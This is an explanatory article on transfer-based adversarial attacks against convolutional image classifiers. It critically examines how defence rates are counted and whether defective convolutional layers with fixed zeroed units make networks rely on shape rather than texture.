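# Architectural defences against transfer-based adversarial attacks on convolutional networks

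## What is a transfer attack, and what counts as resisting one?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks. Small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture, called perturbations, can make such a network misclassify it even when a person sees no difference. The changed picture is called an adversarial example, and it often fools networks other than the one the attacker used to compute it. In a transfer attack, the attacker exploits this by computing the perturbation on one network, the source model, and applying it unchanged to another, the target model, whose parameters (its learned numbers) are hidden from the attacker.

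The usual defence is to train the target on adversarial examples. Architectural defences instead change the network's layers and leave the training data unchanged. In *Defective Convolutional Networks*, for instance, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2019) fix many units near the input at zero and report that the resulting networks withstand transfer attacks far better than ordinary ones. The strength of such a result depends on where the perturbations came from and which images the experimenters counted.

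### The convolutional layer

A colour picture is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. CIFAR-10, the dataset used in most of the experiments on defective networks, contains pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, so each picture consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The results form a new grid, the feature map, which records where the filter's pattern occurs. A layer has many filters, and each one's feature map is a channel of the layer's output. A single entry in a feature map is a unit, or neuron. With $x$ for the input, $w$ and $b$ for the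 weights and the constant, and $f$ for the non-linear function, the layer computes

$$z = f(w \otimes x + b).$$

The next layer takes these feature maps as input. A unit's receptive field is the part of the original picture that can influence it. With 3 × 3 filters, the receptive field covers 9 pixels after one layer and 25 after two, and it grows with each further layer. Units in the bottom layers (those nearest the input) therefore depend on tiny local patterns, while units near the output depend on much of the picture.

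### How attackers compute a perturbation

Let $x$ be a picture that the network correctly classifies as $y$. An adversarial example is a picture $x' = x + \delta$ that the network puts in another class, where the size of $\delta$ is at most $\epsilon$. The ℓ∞ norm measures size as the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8 allows all 3,072 values to move by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Moving every value by 8 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 443. Moving only five values by 200 each gives about the same ℓ2 norm but breaks the ℓ∞ limit. Some papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and write the same ℓ∞ limit as 8/255.

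Most attacks use the gradient of the loss. The loss $J(x, y)$ measures how badly the network does on picture $x$ with true class $y$, and its gradient gives, for each value in the picture, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y)\right).$$

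A toy linear model computes the score $0.5x_1 - 0.3x_2 + 0.2x_3 - 76$ from a picture's three values and answers "cat" when the score is positive. A picture of a cat with values (120, 64, 200) scores 4.8, so the model answers correctly. The loss rises as the score falls, so the signs of the loss gradient are (−, +, −), and a step of $\epsilon = 8$ in those directions gives (112, 72, 192). The score is now −3.2, and the answer is wrong. The step lowered the score by 8 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 1.0 here. With 3,072 values and weights averaging only 0.01 in absolute value, the same step would lower the score by about 246, which is why changes too small to see can add up to a large effect.

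Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time. After every step it clips the picture back to within $\epsilon$ of the original:

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left[x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x^{t}, y)\right)\right], \quad x^0 = x.$$

Luo and colleagues mostly run it for 20 steps of size 1 within ℓ∞ = 16, or for 7 steps of size 2 within ℓ∞ = 8. A variant, MI-FGSM, steps along the sign of a running total of gradients, $g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \nabla_x J / \lVert \nabla_x J \rVert_1$, instead of the sign of the current gradient alone.

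The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack sets no fixed limit. It looks for a small perturbation that still does the job, by minimising

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left\{ s_y(x') - \max_{i \neq y} s_i(x'),\; -\kappa \right\},$$

where $s_i$ is the network's score for class $i$, $c$ balances the two terms, and the confidence $\kappa$ sets how far a wrong class must lead before the search stops caring about the lead. (Luo and colleagues print the difference of scores the other way round, which is the form for an attack that aims at class $y$.) They found that examples with a small $\kappa$ transfer so poorly that even ordinary networks withstand them, and settled on 40 for most source models.

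Adversarial training puts this kind of search inside the training loop. Ordinary training picks the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the limit:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} J_\theta(x + \delta, y)\right].$$

In practice a few PGD steps stand in for the inner maximum, so every training step needs several extra gradient computations.

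### What the attacker knows

All these formulas need the gradient of some model. Whose gradient the attacker can compute separates the main kinds of attack.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | Where the perturbation comes from |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The target's design and parameters | The target's own gradients |
| Grey-box | The target's design, but not its parameters | The gradients of a source model with the same design |
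| Transfer (black-box) | Neither | The gradients of whatever source model the attacker has |
| Decision-based (black-box) | Neither, but the target answers queries with a class | Trial and error on the target |

Grey-box attacks of this sort are transfer attacks with a source model that more closely matches the target. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2020) run them on *Random Mask*, a closely related design, with two kinds of source. The source either shares the target's pattern of zeroed units but starts training from different random initial weights, or has the same proportion of zeroed units in a different random pattern.

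Decision-based attacks use no source model. The boundary attack starts with a picture so noisy that the target already misclassifies it, then moves in random steps towards the original while keeping the picture misclassified. The smaller the final perturbation, the weaker the target. Because this attack needs no gradients, it can expose a defence that relies on gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues consider the number of queries it needs impractical for real systems.

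### Why perturbations carry over

The toy model illustrates one reason that attacks transfer. Suppose a second linear model scores the same picture with weights (0.4, −0.1, 0.3) and the constant −97. The clean picture scores 4.6, and the perturbation computed on the first model lowers the score to −1.8. The attack transfers because the two models' weights have the same signs, so their gradients point in broadly the same direction. Real networks are not linear, but they are often close to linear over the small region that a perturbation can reach. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) traces several earlier explanations of failed transfer to a mismatch between the two models, whether in their gradients near the input or in the features they extract.

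*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes the similar gradients of separately trained networks to the data. It defines a feature as any function $f$ of the picture. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$, and robust if it stays positively correlated under the worst perturbation within the limit. Many useful features are not robust. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust ones, and a perturbation that flips those features then fools both.

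Their main experiment supports this. They perturbed each training picture until a standard network assigned it to some wrong class, relabelled it with that class, and trained a new network on the result. Every picture in the new training set looks mislabelled to a person, yet the new network classified unmodified test pictures well. The perturbations must therefore have carried real information about the classes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) narrow the claim in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They found that the same fragile features are of little use to networks that learn in other ways, for example by filling in masked parts of images, and they call these features shortcuts of a training paradigm. This weakens the idea that the features belong to the data alone, but the explanation of transfer mostly still holds, because source and target in these experiments nearly always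 learn by the same method.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism inside the network. They start from the observation that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap and pushing on one disturbs others. In a small artificial network, they controlled how strongly the inputs were correlated, which determined how the features were arranged. With uncorrelated inputs, networks trained from different random starts ended up with different arrangements, and 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 33% when inputs were correlated in pairs, and to 98% when correlations across all classes forced nearly identical arrangements. Image classifiers showed the same link between overlapping features and the shape of successful attacks,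 but the transfer rates come only from the artificial task. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues claim only that the mechanism is sufficient for adversarial examples to exist.

If similarity drives transfer, the choice of source model matters a great deal. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found strong transfer between close relatives such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201, two sizes of one design, and found that adversarially trained networks make unusually good sources. Adversarial training itself seems to make models more alike. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), adversarially trained classifiers of different designs were sensitive in the same regions of the input, and plain PGD transferred among them about as well as an attack built for transfer. The choice of source also matters in deepfake detection, where *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake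 Detectors?* (2026) concludes that transfer depends on the pairing of source and target, and warns that a low success rate may only mean that the two are a poor match.

### Which images count

The usual measure of resistance is the defence rate, the share of adversarial examples that the target still classifies correctly. This rate depends on which pictures are counted. Suppose an experimenter perturbs 1,000 test pictures on a source model and shows them to a target. The source classifies 950 of the clean versions correctly, and the target classifies 850 correctly.

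| On the clean picture | Pictures | Target right after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 820 | 740 |
| Only the target right | 30 | 26 |
| Only the source right | 130 | 14 |
| Neither right | 20 | 0 |

The same target has a defence rate of 78.0% over all test pictures (780 of 1,000), 90.1% over the clean pictures it gets right (766 of 850), and 79.4% over those the source gets right (754 of 950). The choice of pictures can also reverse a ranking. A rival target that gets 920 clean pictures right, and under attack still gets 782 of those right and no others, scores 78.2% over all pictures, slightly above the first target. Over its own correct pictures it scores 85.0%, well below the first target's 90.1%. Counting only the target's correct pictures isolates the effect of the attack, which is a reasonable aim, but it leaves out any accuracy that the defence lost on clean pictures.

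Luo and colleagues calculate defence rates over more than one set of pictures. Their comparison with adversarial training covers the whole CIFAR-10 validation set. They state that all their other rates cover pictures that the target classifies correctly, but their appendix describes a sample of pictures that the source classifies correctly and whose perturbed versions fool the source. Both conditions can hold at once, and the first appears to, judging by their results. Their most heavily altered network has a defence rate of 97.43% against PGD examples from a DenseNet-121, but a clean accuracy of only 84.53%. The DenseNet classifies 95.62% of test pictures correctly, so even without an attack the target can be right on at most 84.53 / 95.62, or about 88%, of the pictures the source gets right. A rate of 97% is therefore possible only if the count excludes pictures that the target misclassifies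 without an attack.

### Missing a perturbation and having none

A high defence rate against transfer attacks, however it is counted, supports the claim that the target withstands perturbations from the source models in the test. It does not establish the much stronger claim that the target has few adversarial examples of any kind. For example, a third linear model with weights (0.4, 0.5, −0.1) and constant −56 gives the toy picture a score of 4.0. The perturbation from the first model raises this score to 5.6, so the transfer attack fails. But an FGSM step on the third model's own gradient, with the same limit of 8, lowers the score to −4.0.

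Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, produced the same situation with real networks. He attacked a ResNet-18, a common convolutional design, trained on CIFAR-10. He changed the PGD step to push this network towards a chosen wrong class while keeping ten other ResNet-18s on the right one. Within ℓ∞ = 8, the examples fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time and a freshly trained ResNet-18 only 0.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% and 52.1% for ordinary PGD. Almost every picture can therefore have an adversarial example near it that fools one network but rarely fools another of the same design. Ilyas and co-authors accepted the result in their reply and took it as further evidence for their account, because a new network trained on the examples that did not transfer also learned almost nothing about the true classes.

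A defence can resist the standard transfer attacks and still fail against a modified one. Dong and colleagues compared maps of the image regions on which networks base their decisions, and found that ordinary networks use similar regions while several defended ones use different regions. They argue that this difference accounts for much of the defences' resistance to transfer. They therefore computed each perturbation for many slightly shifted copies of the image at once, in practice by blurring the source network's gradient before taking its sign. This makes the perturbation depend less on the exact regions that the source uses. Within ℓ∞ = 16 and without any access to the targets, their best attack had an average success rate of 82% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against eight defences that earlier tests had found robust to black-box attacks.

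## How does a convolutional layer with units fixed at zero work?

A defective convolutional layer is an ordinary convolutional layer in which a random selection of units outputs zero for every image. The experimenter chooses these units once, before training, and never changes the selection. The defective layers sit near the input of an otherwise standard network, which trains on unmodified images in the usual way.

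### From Random Mask to defective layers

The design was first called Random Mask. The public copy of the Random Mask paper dates from July 2020, but the bibliographic database AMiner lists the preprint by Luo and colleagues under 2018, and the paper cites nothing later than that year. AMiner also lists the successor, *Defective Convolutional Layers Learn Robust CNNs* (2019), which was later renamed *Defective Convolutional Networks*. AMiner gives no journal or conference for either paper.

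Luo, Cai and colleagues (2019) motivate the layer with a faulty camera, some of whose pixels come out black in every photograph. People can still recognise the objects in such photographs, but they have to rely on information other than the missing local texture. Unlike the camera, the layer leaves the picture intact and fixes units in the network's feature maps at zero. It also uses a different pattern of zeros for each channel, whereas the camera has a single pattern of black pixels.

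Luo and colleagues use the same layer in both papers but explain it differently. In the Random Mask paper, they argue that masked networks learn how features are distributed in space, for instance that a face has its eyes above its mouth. In the later paper, they argue that masked networks rely on an object's shape instead of its texture. There they draw on experiments by Geirhos, Baker and others, not cited in the Random Mask paper, which suggested that ordinary convolutional networks classify mainly by texture. The two papers' conclusions differ mainly in one phrase: masked networks "capture more information including the pattern of feature distribution" in the first, and "more information other than local textures, especially the shape" in the second.

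Both papers support their explanation with the same test, which measures accuracy on pictures that have been cut into square patches and shuffled. Shuffling both breaks up an object's outline and rearranges its features, so a loss of accuracy fits either explanation.

### The layer step by step

An ordinary convolutional layer multiplies and adds, then applies the activation function $f$. A defective layer has one further step:

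$$x' = w \otimes x + b, \qquad z' = f(x'), \qquad z = M * z'.$$

The mask $M$ is a grid of ones and zeros with the same dimensions as the layer's output, and $*$ means that each output is multiplied by the mask's entry at the same place. Before training, every entry independently becomes 1 with probability $p$, the keep probability, and 0 otherwise. The mask then stays the same during training and use. (In practice the network also applies batch normalisation, which rescales each channel, just before the activation function.)

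For example, suppose that four neighbouring units in one channel have the values (3.1, 0, 1.7, 2.4) after the activation function, and that their mask is (0, 1, 1, 0). The layer's output is then (0, 0, 1.7, 0). The second unit is not masked, so its zero means that the filter's pattern is absent there. The pattern is present at the first and fourth units, but the mask sets their values to zero, so the next layer receives the same number from all three units.

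The mask removes outputs but no parameters. A layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 units has 65,536 outputs, and at $p = 0.1$ the mask keeps about 6,554 of them. With 3 by 3 filters and 64 input channels, the layer has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights with or without the mask, because each filter uses the same weights at every position. The mask keeps each filter's output at about 102 of the 1,024 positions, and only those positions contribute to the gradient that trains the filter's weights.

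In ResNet-18, the network used in most of the design experiments, Luo and colleagues mask the first convolutional layer and the two blocks after it, nine layers in all. In VGG-19, an older design without shortcut connections, they mask the first four of the sixteen convolutional layers. In ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, they mask only the 3 × 3 layers of the first three blocks and leave the 1 × 1 layers between them unmasked. Nine 3 × 3 layers in a row have a receptive field of at least 19 by 19 pixels, more than half the width of a CIFAR-10 image, so the "bottom layers" can detect more than tiny patterns.

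### What is left for the next layer

A 3 × 3 filter in the next layer covers a window of nine positions in each of 64 channels, or 576 inputs. At $p = 0.1$, an average of 57.6 of these inputs work, with a standard deviation of about 7 across windows. Most windows therefore have between 43 and 72 working inputs, scattered over the channels.

The same average can result from very different distributions of working inputs across windows. If all 64 channels share one mask, a position works either in every channel or in none, so the number of working inputs in a window is always a multiple of 64. About 39% of windows ($0.9^9$) then have no working inputs, another 39% have 64, 17% have 128, and the remaining 5% have more. In a window with no working inputs, the filter's output depends only on its constant $b$, so it is the same for every picture.

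The experimenter can also switch off whole channels. About six of the 64 channels then work at every position, and every window again has about 58 working inputs. A channel that is always zero contributes nothing, so this network is equivalent to an ordinary convolutional network with fewer channels.

Luo and colleagues use a similar calculation to explain why a shared mask loses information in the first layer. Each working unit there covers nine pixels, so if only 10% of positions work, they reason, the layer can take in at most 9 × 10% = 90% of the picture. It reaches 90% only if no two working units cover the same pixel. With a random mask they often do, and a pixel away from the edge has a 39% chance that none of the nine units covering it works, so the layer takes in only about 61% of the picture on average. With 64 independent masks, the chance that every channel misses a given pixel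 is $0.9^{576}$, which is practically zero.

### Why position starts to matter

An ordinary convolutional layer treats all positions alike. If an object moves one pixel to the right, its pattern in the feature map moves one unit to the right and otherwise stays the same, except at the edges. A fixed mask breaks this symmetry because the mask does not move with the object.

For example, suppose a filter runs over the one-dimensional image (0, 0, 10, 10, 0, 0) and subtracts each value from its right-hand neighbour. After ReLU, the feature map is (0, 10, 0, 0, 0), where the 10 marks the left edge of the bright patch. The mask (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) sets this 10 to zero, so the edge is lost. If the patch moves one place to the right, the feature map becomes (0, 0, 10, 0, 0), and the mask keeps the edge.

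A second channel with the same filter and the mask (0, 1, 0, 0, 1) would keep the edge in the original picture and lose it in the shifted one. Together the two channels detect the edge in both places, but the network uses two channels to detect one pattern. This is one reason to expect a masked network to lose some clean accuracy and to regain part of it with more channels.

The effect carries over to the next layer, where each filter applies the same weights at every position but covers a different pattern of units fixed at zero. Suppose that a uniform patch gives every working unit the value 1, and that every weight in the next filter is 0.1. At $p = 0.1$ the filter's sum averages 5.76, with a standard deviation of 0.72 across positions, about an eighth of the average. In an ordinary layer the sum would be 57.6 at every position. Batch normalisation cannot remove these differences, because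 it rescales a whole channel at once.

Luo and colleagues argue that these gaps prevent the network from extracting texture accurately but do little to stop it extracting shape, because the working neighbours of a defective unit can still pass the shape on. This is plausible for moderate values of $p$. At $p = 0.5$, the chance that all eight of a unit's neighbours in the same channel are defective is only 0.4%. At $p = 0.1$, where the defence is much stronger, it is 43%, so much of the information about an outline must come from other channels or from units further away.

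The network also cannot fit its weights to one alignment of object and mask, because the same object falls on different parts of the mask during training. On CIFAR-10, each training picture is padded with a border of four pixels, randomly cropped back to its original size and sometimes flipped. The particular draw of the mask seems to matter little, since attacks computed on one masked network succeed about as often against a network with a different draw at the same $p$ as against one with the same draw.

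### The difference from dropout

The equations for a defective layer look almost the same as those for dropout, a common method of preventing a network from fitting its training data too closely, because both multiply the layer's outputs by a random mask of ones and zeros. But dropout draws a new mask for every batch of training pictures, so that units cannot come to depend on particular other units. It uses no mask after training, so the finished network has all its units and full access to local texture.

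Two variants of dropout are designed for convolutional layers. SpatialDropout switches off whole channels, and DropBlock (Ghiasi, Lin and Le, 2018) switches off contiguous blocks of units within a channel. One of the DropBlock paper's reviewers explained that dropping single units at random ignores the correlation between neighbouring units, while dropping a block can remove some of the semantic information entirely.

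| Method | What the mask switches off | During training | In use | Usual place and keep probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Single units | New mask for each batch | No mask | Top layers, high (e.g. 0.9) |
| SpatialDropout | Whole channels | New mask for each batch | No mask | Top layers, high (e.g. 0.9) |
| DropBlock | Blocks of neighbouring units | New mask for each batch | No mask | Top layers, high (e.g. 0.9) |
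| Defective layer | Single units | One fixed mask | The same fixed mask | Bottom layers, low (e.g. 0.1) |

DropBlock is based on the idea that neighbouring units carry much the same information. If so, a few scattered gaps remove little of that information, whether it concerns texture or shape, and defective layers with a high keep probability should have a weak effect. The same reasoning does not apply when the keep probability is low, because only a few scattered units still work.

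Luo and colleagues compared defective layers with SpatialDropout and DropBlock on the whole CIFAR-10 validation set, using adversarial examples generated on a 32-layer wide residual network with perturbations of at most 8. Against FGSM, the defence rate was 52.88% for an unmodified network, 51.63% with SpatialDropout, 51.55% with DropBlock and 86.24% with defective layers ($p = 0.07$). Against PGD, the rates were 15.98%, 14.28%, 12.71% and 88.43%, in the same order.

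Ordinary use of these dropout methods therefore gives no protection. But dropout was applied to the last block with a keep probability of 0.9, and defective units to the first layer and first block with a keep probability of 0.07. Either the location or the number of missing units could account for some of the difference. Isolating the effect of a fixed mask would require running dropout in the same bottom layers at the same keep probability.

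### Which layers to mask

Luo and colleagues' other design experiments keep more of the setup constant. All of them use a ResNet-18 target on CIFAR-10, and the figures below come from attacks computed on a DenseNet-121 using 5,000 test pictures and a perturbation limit of 16. The defence rates appear to leave out the target's errors on clean pictures, so clean accuracy matters too.

FGSM is the safest basis for comparison. Several networks appear in both papers with the same clean accuracy and the same FGSM and CW results to two decimal places, but very different PGD results, so the PGD attacks must have differed. For example, one network with a shared mask has a PGD defence rate of 50.40% in the Random Mask paper and 80.36% in the later one. FGSM is also the harder test for these networks, perhaps because it changes every pixel value by the full 16, while PGD fits its perturbation more closely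 to the source model.

The defence depends heavily on which layers are masked. The unmodified network has a defence rate of 14.91% against FGSM. Masking with $p = 0.3$ raises the rate to 48.57% in the bottom layers but lowers it to 11.23% in the top layers. Clean accuracy falls from 95.33% to 91.83% with masks in the bottom layers, and only to 94.61% with masks in the top layers.

Masking both ends of the network does not combine the benefits of masking each. With $p = 0.3$ throughout, the defence rate drops to 27.43% and clean accuracy to 89.78%, both lower than with masks only at the bottom. With the milder $p = 0.7$ at both ends, the defence rate against FGSM is slightly higher than with the bottom alone (24.15% against 23.29%), but the rate against PGD falls from 51.29% to 45.12%.

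The paper's explanation is that the bottom layers mainly detect edges and shape, while units in the top layers have receptive fields too large to respond to location. This fits the first version of its theory, about the distribution of features, better than the second. If the bottom layers detect shape, masks there should damage shape as well as texture, unless the remaining units compensate. The similarity account of transfer suggests another explanation. Masks near the input change the features that every later layer builds on, whereas masks near the output leave the early features intact, and an ordinary source model probably shares many of those.

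### How to arrange the working units

Lowering the keep probability $p$ in the bottom layers increases resistance but reduces clean accuracy. As $p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05, the FGSM defence rate rises from 30.86% to 48.57%, 79.93% and 87.36%, while clean accuracy falls from 93.39% to 91.83%, 87.68% and 84.53%.

At a given $p$, the arrangement of the working units matters too. The first three networks below have the same average number of working inputs per window, and the fourth has twice as many channels in its masked layers.

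| Masks in the bottom layers, $p = 0.1$ | FGSM defence rate | PGD defence rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent in each channel | 79.93% | 96.70% | 87.68% |
| Whole channels | 19.00% | 53.87% | 93.27% |
| One mask shared by all channels | 39.40% | 80.36% | 74.28% |
| Independent, channels doubled | 68.83% | 93.35% | 90.49% |

The network with whole channels switched off is barely better than the unmodified one against FGSM, but much better against PGD (53.87% compared with 14.14%). It is effectively a narrower ordinary network, so narrowness alone seems to give some resistance to PGD examples from DenseNet-121. Some of the PGD gain in defective networks may therefore not come from gaps within the feature maps.

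Luo and colleagues compare the designs at equal $p$, which favours independent masks in the contest with whole channels, because independent masks at $p = 0.1$ cost 5.6 points more clean accuracy. A comparison at similar clean accuracy is fairer:

| Masks in the bottom layers | $p$ | FGSM defence rate | PGD defence rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole channels | 0.1 | 19.00% | 53.87% | 93.27% |
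| Independent | 0.5 | 30.86% | 70.38% | 93.39% |
| Independent, channels doubled | 0.3 | 30.94% | 76.62% | 93.01% |
| Shared | 0.5 | 48.86% | 85.00% | 92.57% |
| Independent | 0.3 | 48.57% | 86.99% | 91.83% |

Independent masks still protect better than zeroing whole channels, by 12 points against FGSM and 17 against PGD. Gaps within the feature maps therefore add protection beyond what comes from narrowing the network.

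The results for shared masks are harder to reconcile with the paper's explanation. The paper treats different masks for different channels as essential, because each filter can then focus on different input patterns, and it cites the shared mask's low clean accuracy as support. At $p = 0.1$ the shared mask is indeed far worse on both measures. But a shared mask at $p = 0.5$ matches independent masks at $p = 0.3$ against FGSM, with 0.74 points more clean accuracy. Their defence rates differ by 0.29 points, well within the sampling error of about 0.7 points for each rate with 5,000 pictures.

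The match also holds for attacks computed on networks other than DenseNet. Across four such networks, the two designs' FGSM rates differed by at most about one point. Against PGD, however, independent masks at $p = 0.3$ kept a lead of 1 to 5 points.

Dead windows can explain why a shared mask works at one keep probability and fails at another. With a shared mask, 0.2% of windows are dead at $p = 0.5$, 4% at $p = 0.3$ and 39% at $p = 0.1$, and clean accuracy is 92.57%, 89.81% and 74.28% respectively. Lowering $p$ from 0.5 to 0.3 also doesn't improve the shared mask's accuracy against FGSM (48.03%), whereas independent masks at $p = 0.15$ reach 65.27% with a slightly higher clean accuracy of 90.15%. Using different masks in different channels therefore helps when few units work, because the channels together still cover the whole image, but it isn't necessary for moderate resistance.

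At the same $p$ of 0.5, the shared mask gives the stronger defence, 48.86% compared with 30.86% for independent masks. A likely reason is that independent masks let one channel supply what another lacks at the same position. A shared mask removes that position from all channels.

### More channels and several networks

Luo and colleagues added channels to make up for the missing units. At $p = 0.1$, doubling the channels raised clean accuracy by 2.8 points and lowered the FGSM defence rate by 11 points. They describe this as higher accuracy with good robustness, but raising $p$ has much the same effect. With the normal number of channels and $p = 0.15$, the defence rate is 65.27% against FGSM and 94.85% against PGD, and clean accuracy is 90.15%. The wider network at $p = 0.1$ has similar clean accuracy, and its defence rate is 3.6 points higher against FGSM and 1.5 points lower against PGD.

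Luo and colleagues also quadrupled the channels at $p = 0.1$ in the Random Mask paper. Clean accuracy rose to only 90.57%, practically the same as with doubled channels, and the FGSM defence rate fell to 59.64%.

In the network with doubled channels and $p = 0.5$, the masked layers have on average as many working units as those of an unmodified ResNet-18. Its PGD defence rate is still much higher, at 50.16% compared with 14.14%, although the gain against FGSM is small (20.78% compared with 14.91%). A shortage of working units cannot explain the gain against PGD, so the fixed gaps themselves must contribute to it.

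Because the masks are random, networks can also be trained with different masks and their predictions combined. At $p = 0.3$, combining five such networks raised the FGSM defence rate from 48.57% to 51.81% and clean accuracy from 91.83% to 93.31%. Combining five unmodified networks helped less, raising the defence rate from 14.91% to 16.51% and clean accuracy from 95.33% to 96.03%. Among these experiments, only combining networks improved both measures at $p = 0.3$, but it requires training and running five networks instead of one.

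## Do networks with units fixed at zero rely on shape instead of texture?

An object's shape is its outline, and its texture is the fine pattern of its surface, such as fur or bark. Luo and colleagues attribute the resistance of defective networks to a shift from texture to shape. Their argument has three steps:

1. Ordinary convolutional networks classify mainly by texture, and adversarial perturbations fool them by altering local texture while leaving the outline intact.
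2. Units fixed at zero spoil local texture for the next layer, but their working neighbours still pass outlines on.
3. Training therefore leads the network to classify by other signals, above all shape. Small perturbations barely change an object's shape, so they rarely fool the network.

There is good evidence that ordinary networks depend on texture. In *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested networks and people on pictures whose shape and texture point to different classes, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Networks trained on ImageNet strongly favoured the texture, unlike people.

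The evidence that perturbations work through texture is weaker. Luo and colleagues cite *ME-Net* (2019), a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture from the rest. But *ME-Net* contrasts adversarial noise with a picture's global structure, which is not quite the same as contrasting texture with shape. They also cite an example from earlier work by Liu and others, in which an attack made one patch of a panda's skin look like a monkey's face, so the network mistook the panda for a monkey. *Defective Convolutional Networks* treats this as a change of texture, while the Random Mask paper treats it as a feature in the wrong place. A face is also a small shape, so the example does not clearly favour either account.

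It is also unclear why scattered zeros should damage texture more than outlines. Luo and colleagues describe texture as highly redundant and shape as more compact, and random deletion usually does more harm to compact information. Suppose a patch of fur triggers a filter at 100 positions and a corner of the outline triggers it at one. At $p = 0.1$, about ten of the responses to the fur survive, and the chance that none does is 0.003%. The response to the corner has a 10% chance of surviving. But recognising a particular texture may require the next layer to compare neighbouring units, and the chance that all nine units in a 3 × 3 window of one channel survive is one in a billion. Which effect is larger depends on the texture signals that networks use, and finding that out requires experiments.

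Luo and colleagues cite resistance to transfer attacks and random noise as further evidence that the networks rely on shape. But reliance on shape was proposed to explain this resistance, and other explanations also predict it. Evidence for a shift to shape has to come from tests that vary shape and texture separately.

### Two tests on ImageNet

The first test, patch shuffling, cuts each picture into a $k \times k$ grid and rearranges the pieces, which destroys shape but keeps texture. The second test uses Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet from Geirhos and colleagues that heavily distorts local textures but keeps the objects' overall shapes. A network that relies more on shape should do worse on the shuffled pictures and better on the stylised ones.

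Luo and colleagues trained an ordinary and a defective version ($p = 0.1$ in the bottom layers) of five network designs on unmodified ImageNet pictures. For each pair, they chose validation pictures that both versions classified correctly, so both start at 100% accuracy. The table lists the ordinary version's accuracy first, then the defective version's. SENet-18 is a variant of ResNet-18 that also learns how strongly to weight each channel.

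| Design | Shuffled 2 × 2 | Shuffled 4 × 4 | Shuffled 8 × 8 | Stylised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.53% → 96.32% | 84.36% → 56.91% | 20.08% → 9.04% | 15.33% → 20.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.80% → 98.30% | 87.34% → 65.87% | 18.00% → 9.23% | 15.12% → 21.16% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.55% → 92.23% | 85.87% → 47.82% | 18.78% → 7.52% | 15.53% → 19.09% |
| SENet-18 | 98.88% → 92.39% | 75.57% → 46.94% | 14.61% → 7.07% | 15.83% → 18.79% |
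| VGG-19 | 99.10% → 97.98% | 81.58% → 71.85% | 15.45% → 11.00% | 6.17% → 13.98% |

All twenty comparisons go in the predicted direction. On 4 × 4 shuffled pictures, the defective versions score 9.7 (VGG-19) to 38.1 (DenseNet-121) points lower than the ordinary ones. On stylised pictures, they score 3.0 (SENet-18) to 7.8 (VGG-19) points higher.

The Random Mask paper contains an earlier shuffle test with a milder mask. Luo and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with one masked at $p = 0.3$, using 5,000 pictures that both networks classified correctly with more than 99% confidence. On 4 × 4 shuffled pictures, the ordinary network scored 82.66% and the masked one 64.00%. This gap of 18.7 points is smaller than the 27.5 points at $p = 0.1$, so the gap seems to grow as more units are fixed at zero, although the two tests chose their pictures differently.

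Even so, the defective networks still use a great deal of local information. In the Random Mask test the pictures were 224 pixels wide, so each piece of a 4 × 4 grid was 56 pixels wide, large enough to hold a whole eye or wheel. The defective ResNet-18 recognises more than half of the pictures cut up this way. With an 8 × 8 grid it still recognises 9%, about 90 times what guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would achieve. At most, the shuffle test shows that defective networks rely less on local detail than ordinary ones do, not that they have replaced texture with shape.

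### Other reasons why shuffling might hurt

Even among pictures chosen because both networks classify them correctly, the correct class may lead by a wide margin in one network and a narrow margin in the other. The narrow lead is easier to overturn.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the correct class leads by an average of 6 points in the ordinary network and 4.3 in the defective one, with a standard deviation of 2 in both, and that shuffling lowers every lead by 4. After shuffling, the ordinary network still gets 84% of the pictures it first classified correctly right, and the defective one 57%. These are almost exactly the published figures for ResNet-18, even though shuffling lowers the leads equally in both networks.

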